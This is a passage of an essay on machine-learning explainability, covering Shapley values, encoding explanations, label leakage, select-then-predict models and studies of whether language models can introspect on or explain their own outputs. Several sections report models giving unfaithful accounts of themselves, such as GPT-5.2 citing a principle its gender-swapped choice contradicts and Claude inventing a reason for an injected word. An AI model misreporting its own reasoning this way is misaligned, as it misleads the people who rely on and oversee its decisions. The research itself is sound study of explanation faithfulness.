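"True to the data" also promises less than a scientist may hope for. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading G depends on the grams of carbohydrate eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), plus some noise U:

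G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

Without noise, a diabetic patient who ate nothing and a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate both have a reading of 125. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation for a high reading, so Shapley values computed from the data associate carbohydrate negatively with diabetes. Someone who took these values as medical findings would conclude that one big breakfast protects against the disease.

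The interventional version would not prevent this mistake. A model that predicts diabetes well from G and C has to lower its estimate when C is high, so a faithful explanation will also give carbohydrate a negative share. To avoid the mistake, Martin and Haufe had to add a diagram showing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose and that neither affects the other. With this diagram, their modified Shapley values give carbohydrate no importance for diabetes.

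### From an accurate model to a claim about the world

Oh and Jin argue that this gap remains no matter how accurate the model or how faithful the explanation. They focus on scientists who explain a model to learn about the causes and mechanisms behind a phenomenon.

Their premise is that faithfulness depends on the model alone. That is true of an interventional Shapley value or a circuit, but a conditional Shapley value also depends on correlations among real people. Oh and Jin allow for this with a weaker premise, that an explanation draws at most on a record of the phenomenon's inputs and outputs, never on its inner workings. The breakfast example supports the weaker premise, because the record was correct and still suggested an absurd cause.

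They also hold that a model can predict a phenomenon without working the way the phenomenon does. Their evidence includes networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images, and maps of the important pixels highlighted the images' edges and the markers that show left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps correctly showed what the networks relied on. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers only showed which source an image came from. The networks' performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

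Testing at new hospitals exposed that error, but it can't expose every error of this kind. Oh and Jin suggest that a network might rely on how patients lie or stand for the X-ray. If sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital, a network that relies on posture will make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. An X-ray of one sick patient in a healthy patient's position would, but someone has to arrange that case or find a ward that puts every patient in the same position.

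A model could predict the right output for every possible input and still work differently from the phenomenon. If some natural process added a and b and then multiplied the sum by c, a program that computes a·c + b·c would predict it perfectly. A faithful explanation of the program would describe multiplying a by c and b by c, which the natural process doesn't do.

Oh and Jin conclude that accuracy and faithfulness can't justify a claim about a phenomenon's structure, even a true one, because a scientist could have both and still be wrong. This is too strict as a general rule about evidence. A smoke alarm going off is a reason to think there is a fire, even though alarms sometimes go off without one. Similarly, if training usually led models to learn the phenomenon's structure, a faithful explanation of an accurate model would be good evidence about that structure. But to know how often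 this happens, scientists would have to compare models with phenomena they already understand. They would still need knowledge from outside the model, so the paper's main conclusion holds.

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that we have better reason to believe a pattern is real if several partly independent methods lead to the same explanation. He cites a study of data on reoffending, in which models with almost the same accuracy gave very different weight to race and criminal history. An explanation could be faithful to any one of these models, but it would be a poor guide to what matters in the data. Agreement between models helps to rule out the quirks of a single model, but not the use of patients' posture in X-rays, since every model trained on those images could learn to rely on it.

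The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more hopeful. On her view, as Oh and Jin report it, a model can help us understand a phenomenon without resembling it, as highly idealised scientific models do, provided that something suitable links the model to the phenomenon. The link might be a well-confirmed theory or independent evidence about the features the model uses. Even then, Sullivan claims only that such models show how a phenomenon could arise. Oh and Jin agree that an explanation can suggest hypotheses in this way, but they emphasise that the link comes from outside the model. They make the same point about models with known causes built into their structure, because the explanation then repeats what the designers already knew.

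The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. A list of genes from a faithful explanation can save a laboratory years of work by helping it choose which experiments to run first, but the laboratory still has to run them to find out whether a gene affects the response to a drug.

### A priest's visit

Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital. A visit from a priest was one of the factors that strongly indicated a patient would soon die. The prediction is accurate, and an explanation that cites the visit can be faithful to the model. But the visit doesn't cause the death, so banning priests from the hospital would save no patients and would only make the model's predictions worse.

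The example is difficult because the illness also helps to explain the output. A failing organ leads staff or relatives to expect a death, somebody calls a priest, the visit is recorded in the model's input, and the model returns a high risk. Suppose the model uses only the visit, and visits are strongly correlated with kidney failure, as in the earlier example, with the visit as x₁ and kidney failure as x₂. The conditional version would attribute part of the output to kidney failure, and doctors would find that explanation much more sensible. It might identify a real cause of both the death and the output. But the correlation alone can't establish that, and a doctor could easily conclude that the model had used the patient's kidney results when it had not.

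Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford and the article's main source, thinks doctors may not need any explanation here. If it is too late to treat the patient, the useful step is to call the family, and knowing that nine of the last ten such predictions were right is enough reason to do so. An explanation that mentions the priest could do harm by making doctors distrust an accurate model.

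This argument works well for a doctor at the bedside, but it is weaker for whoever decides where to use the model, because a record of past accuracy doesn't show what that accuracy depends on. A model that relies on priests' visits may give staff little new information, since someone had to expect the death before calling the priest. It would also raise false alarms in a hospital where a priest visits every new patient, and the faithful explanation would let managers foresee this before installing the model.

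## Explanations that give away the prediction without explaining it

An explanation that cites a priest's visit at least names something in the patient's record that the model used. Other explanations let an observer predict the model's output perfectly without showing which parts of the input led to it.

Suppose a developer builds an image classifier in two parts. The first part, the selector, examines a whole photograph and keeps one pixel. The second part, the predictor, receives only that pixel, in its original position with everything else covered, and returns "cat" or "dog". The developer hopes the selector will keep an informative pixel, such as one from an ear, which can serve as the rationale. But the selector itself learns to recognise the animal, and keeps the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog. Both corners are blank background in every photograph.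 The predictor learns which animal each corner stands for and always answers correctly.

This rationale is ideal by the test of sufficiency, because the predictor needs only the selected pixel. But it is worthless to a person, because the pixel looks the same in photographs of cats and dogs. The selector distinguished them, and the rationale doesn't explain how. This is an *encoding explanation*, meaning that its form gives away the output, here through the pixel's position.

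### Codes that two networks learn together

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that popular explanation methods do this. The methods train a selector and a predictor jointly to maximise

E[log p(y | kept features) − λ × (number of kept features)]

where y is the correct class and λ sets the price of keeping a feature. The first term rewards the pair when the predictor gives the correct class a high probability. It makes no difference whether the predictor got there from a pixel's colour or from its position. The second term, which is meant to keep explanations short, favours the code. An honest rationale for "cat" might need dozens of pixels, and each one costs λ, while a code needs one. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a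 penalty keeps at most one feature per input.

They tried one of these methods, L2X, on small images of handwritten digits. With one pixel per image, it classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, close to the 97.8 per cent of a network that received every pixel. Knowing whether one pixel is ink or paper isn't enough to tell ten digits apart, so nearly all the information must have been in which pixel was chosen.

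Their test for such codes, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with a new one, trained on images in which a coin toss decides whether to keep or cover each pixel. Because the tosses are unrelated to what an image shows, the new predictor can't learn to read a class from the pattern of covered pixels. The tester then gives it the selector's choices. If it receives only a blank corner, it can only guess between cat and dog. With L2X's single pixels, accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0 to 11.4 per cent, where guessing would get about 10 per cent.

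REAL-X, their own explanation method, trains its selector with a predictor of this second kind, which never learns patterns in the selector's choices. On the digits, its selections gave 86.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, against 50.3 per cent for INVASE, another jointly trained method. REAL-X should do well on EVAL-X, since its selector was trained on nearly the same test. The scores also depend on how well the evaluator handles very small selections. Random masking during its training left about 392 of a digit image's 784 pixels visible, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything it was trained on. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, but it makes comparisons between methods that keep different numbers of pixels less reliable.

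Chest X-rays provided a more independent check. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half the patients had. L2X's selections gave 75.0 per cent accuracy with its own predictor and 54.0 per cent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. People's opinions are usually poor evidence of faithfulness, but radiologists know how to judge whether an image shows the size of a heart.

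But their verdict is about hearts and X-rays, and REAL-X learned from the patients' diagnoses. To explain a particular model, a researcher would have to train on that model's outputs instead. Even then, EVAL-X will rate two features equally if they always have the same value, even when the model uses only one of them. Like the conditional version of Shapley values, EVAL-X measures what someone could infer from a feature. It can therefore detect an explanation that encodes the prediction, but it doesn't establish which features the model used.

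### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a condition that researchers can test. Let v be the features that the method selects, a their values, and y the label. Let E_v be 1 when the method selects exactly v, and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for explanations that it gives with more than zero probability,

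P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

The right side is the probability of the label for someone who knows only the values of the selected features. The left side is its probability for someone who also knows that the method selected them. If half the photographs are of cats, a blank top-left corner leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.5. Knowing that the method selected that corner raises it to 1. A method that always shows the same pixel cannot encode the label, because its choice never varies.

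The definition also covers explanations that look much more reasonable. In one of Puli and colleagues' experiments, each picture has a coloured area, an upper animal and a lower animal. The correct label is the upper animal if the colour is blue and the lower animal if it is red. One explanation method shows only the animal that determined the label. If both colours and both animals are equally common, a dog in the upper position makes the label "dog" 75 per cent likely, since the label is certain to be "dog" if the colour is blue and 50 per cent likely to be if the colour is red. But the method shows the upper animal only when the colour is blue, so anyone who knows how the method works and sees a dog there can be certain that the label is "dog". The explanation leaves out the colour, which is the reason the upper animal determined the label.

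Jethani and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal blood level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan will help predict survival. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows only the heart scan omits the blood test that made the scan relevant.

Puli and colleagues scored five methods on the pictures of cats and dogs, with higher scores better on every test.

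| What the method shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Whichever area best suggests the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| An area whose position is a code for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

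ROAR, the test that deletes the selected features and retrains, gives two of the encoding methods the top score. Once the animal that determines the label is deleted, the colour and the other animal contain no information about the label, so leaving the colour out of the explanation doesn't lower its score. Puli and colleagues prove that a test based on FRESH, a system that trains its selector and predictor separately, has the same flaw.

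EVAL-X does better. Its best possible score always goes to a method that does not encode, a property that Puli and colleagues call weak detection. But it still ranks "only the animal that counts" above "always the lower animal", which is less informative but hides nothing. Strong detection requires every non-encoding method to outscore every encoding one. To get it, they subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(E_v ; y | x_v)

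The EVAL-X score is the average log-probability of the correct label given only the selected values. The term I is the information that the choice of features adds about the label beyond their values, and it is zero only if the method does not encode. When α was 20, every encoding method scored below −0.69, the score for guessing between two equally common labels.

Both scores rely on trained networks to estimate the probabilities, and the estimates can be badly wrong. *Don't be fooled* (2023) uses an evaluator like EVAL-X for attribution methods that receive the correct label along with the input. Puli and colleagues point out that in that paper's experiment on photographs of the retina, small selections scored higher than whole photographs. A part can't contain more information than the whole, so the estimates must have been wrong. A large α increases the risk, because a small error in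 I can then give a good explanation a bad score.

Weak detection would be enough if explanations could be as long as necessary, but people want them short. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one area per picture, it showed the animal that counts without the colour on every picture in the dataset. A full explanation needs two areas, and the single area that scores best under EVAL-X is chosen using the colour, which the explanation hides. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but it still encoded when the limit was too tight.

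### When the words contain the answer

Language models do something similar when they select words to explain an answer. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either let this stand or said to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words on which it had based its selection. Llama 3 picked "hollow" when the first sentence stood and "resplendent" when the adjectives were to be swapped. In more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it picked the right adjective but left out the second sentence. That sentence must have affected the selection, because changing it changed which adjective the model picked, but a reader of the explanation would think that only the adjective mattered.

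A free-text explanation can state the prediction outright, without encoding it. For example, "The reviewer disliked the film, so the review is negative" lets anyone predict the output without identifying what in the review led to it. This problem, called *label leakage*, undermines the most obvious way to score written explanations, which is to count how often an observer who reads one can predict the model's output.

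Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, have the observer make three guesses about each output: one from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone, and one from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the third guess is right. For each output, the explanation's effect is the difference between the first two guesses, with 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages this effect separately for non-leaking and leaking explanations, then takes the mean of the two averages:

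LAS = ½(LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose a model explains 100 outputs, and 90 of the explanations leak. For those 90, an observer guesses 60 outputs correctly from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 33.3 points. For the other ten, the observer gets six right from the input alone but only five with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 66 to 95 per cent, but the LAS score, which averages the two changes, is only (33.3 − 10)/2, or 11.7 points.

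Subtracting the second guess removes credit for outputs that anyone could have predicted from the input. Giving the two groups equal weight stops a large number of leaking explanations from hiding the effect of the rest. On a set of common-sense questions, one model wrote its explanations after choosing its answers, and the observer (another language model) predicted 92.3 per cent of those answers. When people explained their own answers, the observer predicted 90.1 per cent. The LAS scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the people's.

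But LAS doesn't remove leakage from the score. The 33.3 points in the example would have been the same if all 90 explanations had read "The answer is negative". Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. They estimate that people's explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on the common-sense questions and about 97 per cent on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Half of the human score on that second task therefore comes from about 3 per cent of the explanations. The automated observer is also an imperfect substitute for a person. When three of the researchers did its job for 600 examples, their results for individual explanations had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the observer's.

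Asking people to rate the explanations would make the problem worse. Hase and colleagues collected ratings from online workers, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Penalising leakage in training helped only a little. In one case it cut the share of explanations that leaked the answer from 85.6 to 75.2 per cent, but only one of four changes in leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was statistically significant. In a later measure, normalized simulatability gain, the observer predicts the model's outputs for other inputs, which an explanation does not give away just by stating the original output.

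### Computing the prediction from the explanation

Some designers try to avoid these problems by making the explanation a step in the computation. The output then depends on the explanation, so it seems the explanation has to be faithful.

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, built models of this type. One of their tasks was to predict from a satellite image and a household's survey answers whether the household was poor. A neural network processes the image and produces a set of weights θ, and a simple linear model applies these weights to the survey answers x:

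P(y | x, θ) = softmax(θᵀx)

Softmax turns the weighted sums into probabilities. The weights are the explanation, and they can differ between a city and a village. The model uses these same weights in its final step, so the explanation necessarily matches that step.

Yet this design can produce a code too. If the image alone reveals that an area is poor, the network may learn one set of weights that gives "poor" for almost any survey answers and another that gives "not poor". The explanation would then list weights for the answers when the answers made no difference. Al-Shedivat and colleagues recognised the danger and added a term to the training that rewards weights from which the class is hard to guess. They also prove that the survey answers must then raise accuracy by at least

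(δ − 1)/log₂K − ε

where K is the number of classes, ε the model's error rate, and δ the uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the weights. With ten equally common classes and weights that reveal nothing, that is 70 percentage points minus the error rate. With two classes, δ can't exceed 1, so the bound never rises above zero. For "poor" and "not poor" it guarantees nothing, although the extra term did help on a small artificial dataset with two classes.

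*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The second half of the title refers to the "Rashomon" effect, in which many different accounts fit the same data about equally well. One copy of a language model reads labelled records and writes rules, such as that a high balance makes recently joined bank customers more likely to leave. A second copy uses the rules to help predict outcomes, and a third examines the mistakes and revises the instructions for writing rules. The system repeats this many times, varying the wording and which fifth of the features is hidden, and keeps the claims that most of the resulting explanations share.

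General rules of this sort can't encode the answer for a particular customer, because the model writes them before it sees that customer. They also affect the predictions. On simulated credit scores, the typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with one that contained 10 per cent noise, and 0.81 with the correct one. But the second copy receives the customer's record as well as the rules, and the only thing restricting it to the rules is an instruction in the prompt. On a competition dataset about which bank customers leave, the system was right in 92.1 per cent of cases, and a version that wrote no explanations was right in 90.3 per cent. Most of that accuracy therefore didn't depend on having rules, and the results don't show whether a particular prediction followed from them. The tests of explanation quality don't show this either, because Li defines faithfulness as closeness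 to the true relationships in the data. One could test it by reversing a rule and checking whether the predictions change for the customers it covers.

### The choice that stays unexplained

*Select-then-predict* models enforce the restriction that Li only requests in a prompt. A selector highlights some words in a text, and the predictor receives only those words. Many researchers accept the highlights as faithful by construction, since no other word can have reached the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object that this argument leaves out how the selector chose the words.

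Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose "Iran" appears mostly in negative reviews in the training data and predicts a negative label better than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing a country as a reason. It predicts "negative" from "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then returns "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the output would have been "positive". The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received but misleads readers about why the system returned "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg describe the real sequence as predict, select, predict, with the first prediction hidden.

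Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for codes. They trained a new classifier to predict the outputs of three such systems from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time for one jointly trained system and 54 per cent for FRESH. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors use the positions. Reviewers who dislike a film may put their verdict in a different place from those who like it. But the result does show that the design doesn't rule out a code. Training the two parts separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the selector can still learn the task.

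A selector that knew nothing about the task could not decide the answer in advance, but it would have to summarise the text for any question that might follow. Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that did this, so they propose changing the order. In *predict-select-verify*, the predictor first classifies the whole text. The selector then looks for a highlight that supports this output, and the system checks that the predictor returns the same output from the highlight alone. The predictor's training includes texts with random words hidden, so that it can handle partial inputs. Since many highlights may pass the check, Jacovi and Goldberg choose ones that help explain why the model returned this class rather than a particular alternative.

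The selector can no longer cause the output, because the output comes first. Accuracy doesn't suffer either, whereas select-then-predict models made between 13 and 22 per cent more errors on film reviews than comparable models that read everything. But the highlight is only evidence that would have been enough for the same output, and Jacovi and Goldberg don't present it as everything the predictor considered. In the review of the film about Iran, "disappointed" could pass the check, since a predictor that receives only that word may well return "negative". The output for the whole review could still have depended on "Iran".

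## Whether a model can explain its own output

A predict-select-verify system chooses its highlight after it has the output, so the highlight can't have caused the output. The same is true of a language model's explanation when someone asks for it after reading the answer. Suppose the bank drops its scoring formula and gives Dana's form to a language model, which writes "deny". When Dana asks why, the model writes that her debts are high for her income and that borrowers in her area have often defaulted. A lender might well refuse her for those reasons, but that doesn't show that they led the model to write "deny".

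Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that no such text can explain the output. His argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of an output reports the process that produced it.
2. When a model explains its own output, it runs again and predicts one token after another to satisfy the new request.
3. The new run has no access to the process behind the earlier output, meaning the training data, parameters or activations involved.
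4. A run without that access cannot report the process.

The model's account of its own output is therefore an "exoplanation", Sarkar's term for a statement that looks like an explanation but isn't one, because it cannot be grounded in the mechanism that generated the output. It may happen to be correct, and Sarkar thinks it can help people examine the output critically. He adds that an explanation requested in the same prompt as the answer is still an exoplanation.

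Someone who judges explanations by how useful they are will reject the first premise. But people who accept that premise can also doubt the argument, because its claims about access are weaker than they seem.

### What the later run can draw on

Sarkar is right about the training data, since a model has no list of the documents that shaped its weights. The parameters are a less simple case because the same ones produce both the answer and the explanation. Even so, a system can use a number without being able to report it. The bank's old program, for example, would add ten points for each missed payment even if no one had written a command to print that number.

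He is wrong about activations, at least when the explanation continues the same conversation. A transformer computes vectors for each token at every layer and can use them when it processes later tokens. It normally stores these vectors to save time. When the model writes "her debts are high", each word can depend on the vectors it computed while reading Dana's form and choosing "deny". Even if the system had deleted them, the model would compute the same ones again from the same text. Whether the model uses this information when it writes about itself is an open question.

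Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could detect a concept injected into its internal states. While the model processed a short opening exchange, they injected a concept such as "death" by adding a vector to those states. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the states stored during the opening exchange.

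When they asked the question without further information, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When they added a document describing how a model might reach its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 0.8 and 39.9 per cent. The model could therefore use its earlier states to answer a question about them, which Sarkar's argument rules out.

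The ability was inconsistent. The document that helped this model lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injections also changed the Qwen model's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Some of the "yes" answers may therefore reflect general confusion. But confusion can't explain all the results, because under the best prompt the model also picked several of the injected concepts from a list far more often than chance, although it never picked "cats" or "bread".

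Lindsey ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its own output. He asked Claude Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called it an accident. The model was more likely to say it had meant the word if he had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence, but not if he injected the concept after the forced reply. The model's answer therefore depended on its state before the word appeared.

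But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The real cause was Lindsey's injection, which the model didn't mention. The same reply thus contained a claim that depended on the model's earlier state and an invented story about that state, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording which was which.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found the same mixture in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, which tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. They told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. With injections at the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported a thought in 53.9 per cent of the usable trials, and in none of the 30 trials without an injection. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent of trials, and 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

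The model's mistakes did not resemble the right answers, as they should have if it had been reading the content of the injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects that something is unusual and then guesses what, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers named a plausible cause for their choice. Some of the detections are also doubtful, because in one of the better settings the same model responded 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

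*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. Some internal features promote the answer "no" by default, and others suppress them in response to an injection. The model lacks this circuit when it has had only its initial training on text. At that stage, it reported injections in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In another model, whose training stages are public, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

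Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's internal states that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's statement that it can't observe itself is therefore weak evidence that it can't. Sarkar proposes that chatbots should respond to requests for explanations with a disclaimer that they are "incapable of explaining" their own behaviour. That might make users more careful, but a disclaimer that is the same every time doesn't help them understand why the model produced a particular output.

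These experiments refute the claim that access is impossible, but they don't show that a model asked about Dana will report what led to "deny". An injected vector is a disturbance that never occurs in ordinary use, and noticing one is much simpler than tracing which parts of a form affected a decision.

### Accuracy without a record of the earlier run

The last of Sarkar's premises fails for a different reason. When the auditor runs Dana's form through the old scoring program with a new postcode, the new run has no record of the earlier one, but it is still excellent evidence about why the earlier run returned "deny". The same formula produced both outputs.

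A language model might similarly work out internally what it would return for another address, then report whether that address would have changed its decision. A model with different weights would then give a different report. Such a report is better than an outsider's correct guess because it depends on the mechanism, even though it doesn't draw on any memory of the earlier run.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, call this self-simulation and suggest it as one way models could know about themselves. The researchers asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to reply without first writing out the answer or any reasoning. They did poorly until the researchers trained them on examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

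Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. This suggests that Llama used information about itself that wasn't in the examples. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by training it further, it still predicted itself well without new examples for the questions. Self-prediction failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

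*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that this advantage may come from differences between the two models, such as their training data, rather than from introspection. Llama may learn patterns typical of Llama more easily than GPT-4o does. According to Lindsey, later comparisons found that models predict similar models better, and that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what this similarity explains.

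The objection is a good reason not to call the ability introspection, but a weaker reason to doubt that a model can explain its output. If a prediction is accurate because the same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour, it still depends on those weights. The objection does mean that a close relative of the model might explain the output nearly as well.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) distinguish introspection from accurate self-report in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can now say correctly that he has a fever, and his answer depends on his fever, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. The paper reserves "introspection" for methods more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount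 of computation or less. That is a sensible test of whether asking the model is worth the trouble, but an explanation doesn't have to pass it, because the thermometer reading is well grounded no matter who reports it.

In their own experiment, they asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their "temperature", a setting that makes word choice more or less random, was high or low. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own setting no better than other models did, or than chance. The test was a hard one for self-knowledge because the setting takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network's internal states don't record it. But the result shows how a model can produce a confident account of itself from general knowledge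 about models.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

Most users want explanations of ordinary outputs, where nobody has injected anything. To test such explanations, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of real cases from seven datasets in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and asked each for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease and whether an employee will soon leave. Another set posed moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

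For each case, the researchers picked a second one from the same dataset that differed only slightly, usually in one or two features. Another language model, the predictor, received both cases and the original model's answer to the first. It guessed how the original model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The original model then answered the second case. Five predictors did this for 7,000 pairs of cases.

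If A₀ is the predictors' average accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without the explanation, so the score measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a score of 34.7 per cent. Because the predictors guess the answer to a different question, label leakage can't inflate the score.

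Every model's explanations improved predictions overall. The gains ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for a small Gemma 3 model. Among the commercial models, bigger ones did not consistently do better. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8 per cent on diabetes and only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

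Even a perfect explanation could not have brought the gain to 100 per cent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached 77.8 per cent, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. Between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of explanations met this condition, depending on the model. Some of these explanations clearly were highly misleading, but the label is a little too strong because the count includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

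In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although the same principle would have meant continuing and killing the four women. Both choices killed the men, which fits a preference for sparing women. The stated principle fits only the first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

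### Explanations by other models

A predictor might do better with any sensible explanation, whatever its source. A medical argument for "heart disease" could help by pointing to features that any competent judge would consider important. Predictors also tended to predict a different answer whenever the case changed. One wrongly predicted a change 35.4 per cent of the time without an explanation and 18.2 per cent with one. An explanation could have reduced this error just by making the original answer look well supported.

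Mayne and colleagues tested how much a model's own explanation added by replacing it with one from another family's model that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
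| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers better than another model's explanations did. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. In a second case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted the model's answer to the second case when they had its own explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

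The advantage was small, however. Other models' explanations provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from another capable model, just as the consultant can explain most of the bank's refusals without having seen its formula.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge, and conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because the outside models were explaining their own answers and shared only one answer to one question with the original model. None of them had studied its other outputs. An observer who had seen a thousand of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might have noticed how much weight it gives to time at the company. Binder and colleagues did train their outside model on the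 original model's outputs, so their comparison is the fairer test of privileged access, although it involved predictions rather than explanations.

### Whether prediction shows faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues assume that every faithful explanation helps people predict the model. Even if this is true, an unfaithful explanation can also help them predict it. For example, suppose a program computes a·c + b·c. Someone who wrongly believes that it adds a and b first, then multiplies the sum by c, can still predict all its outputs.

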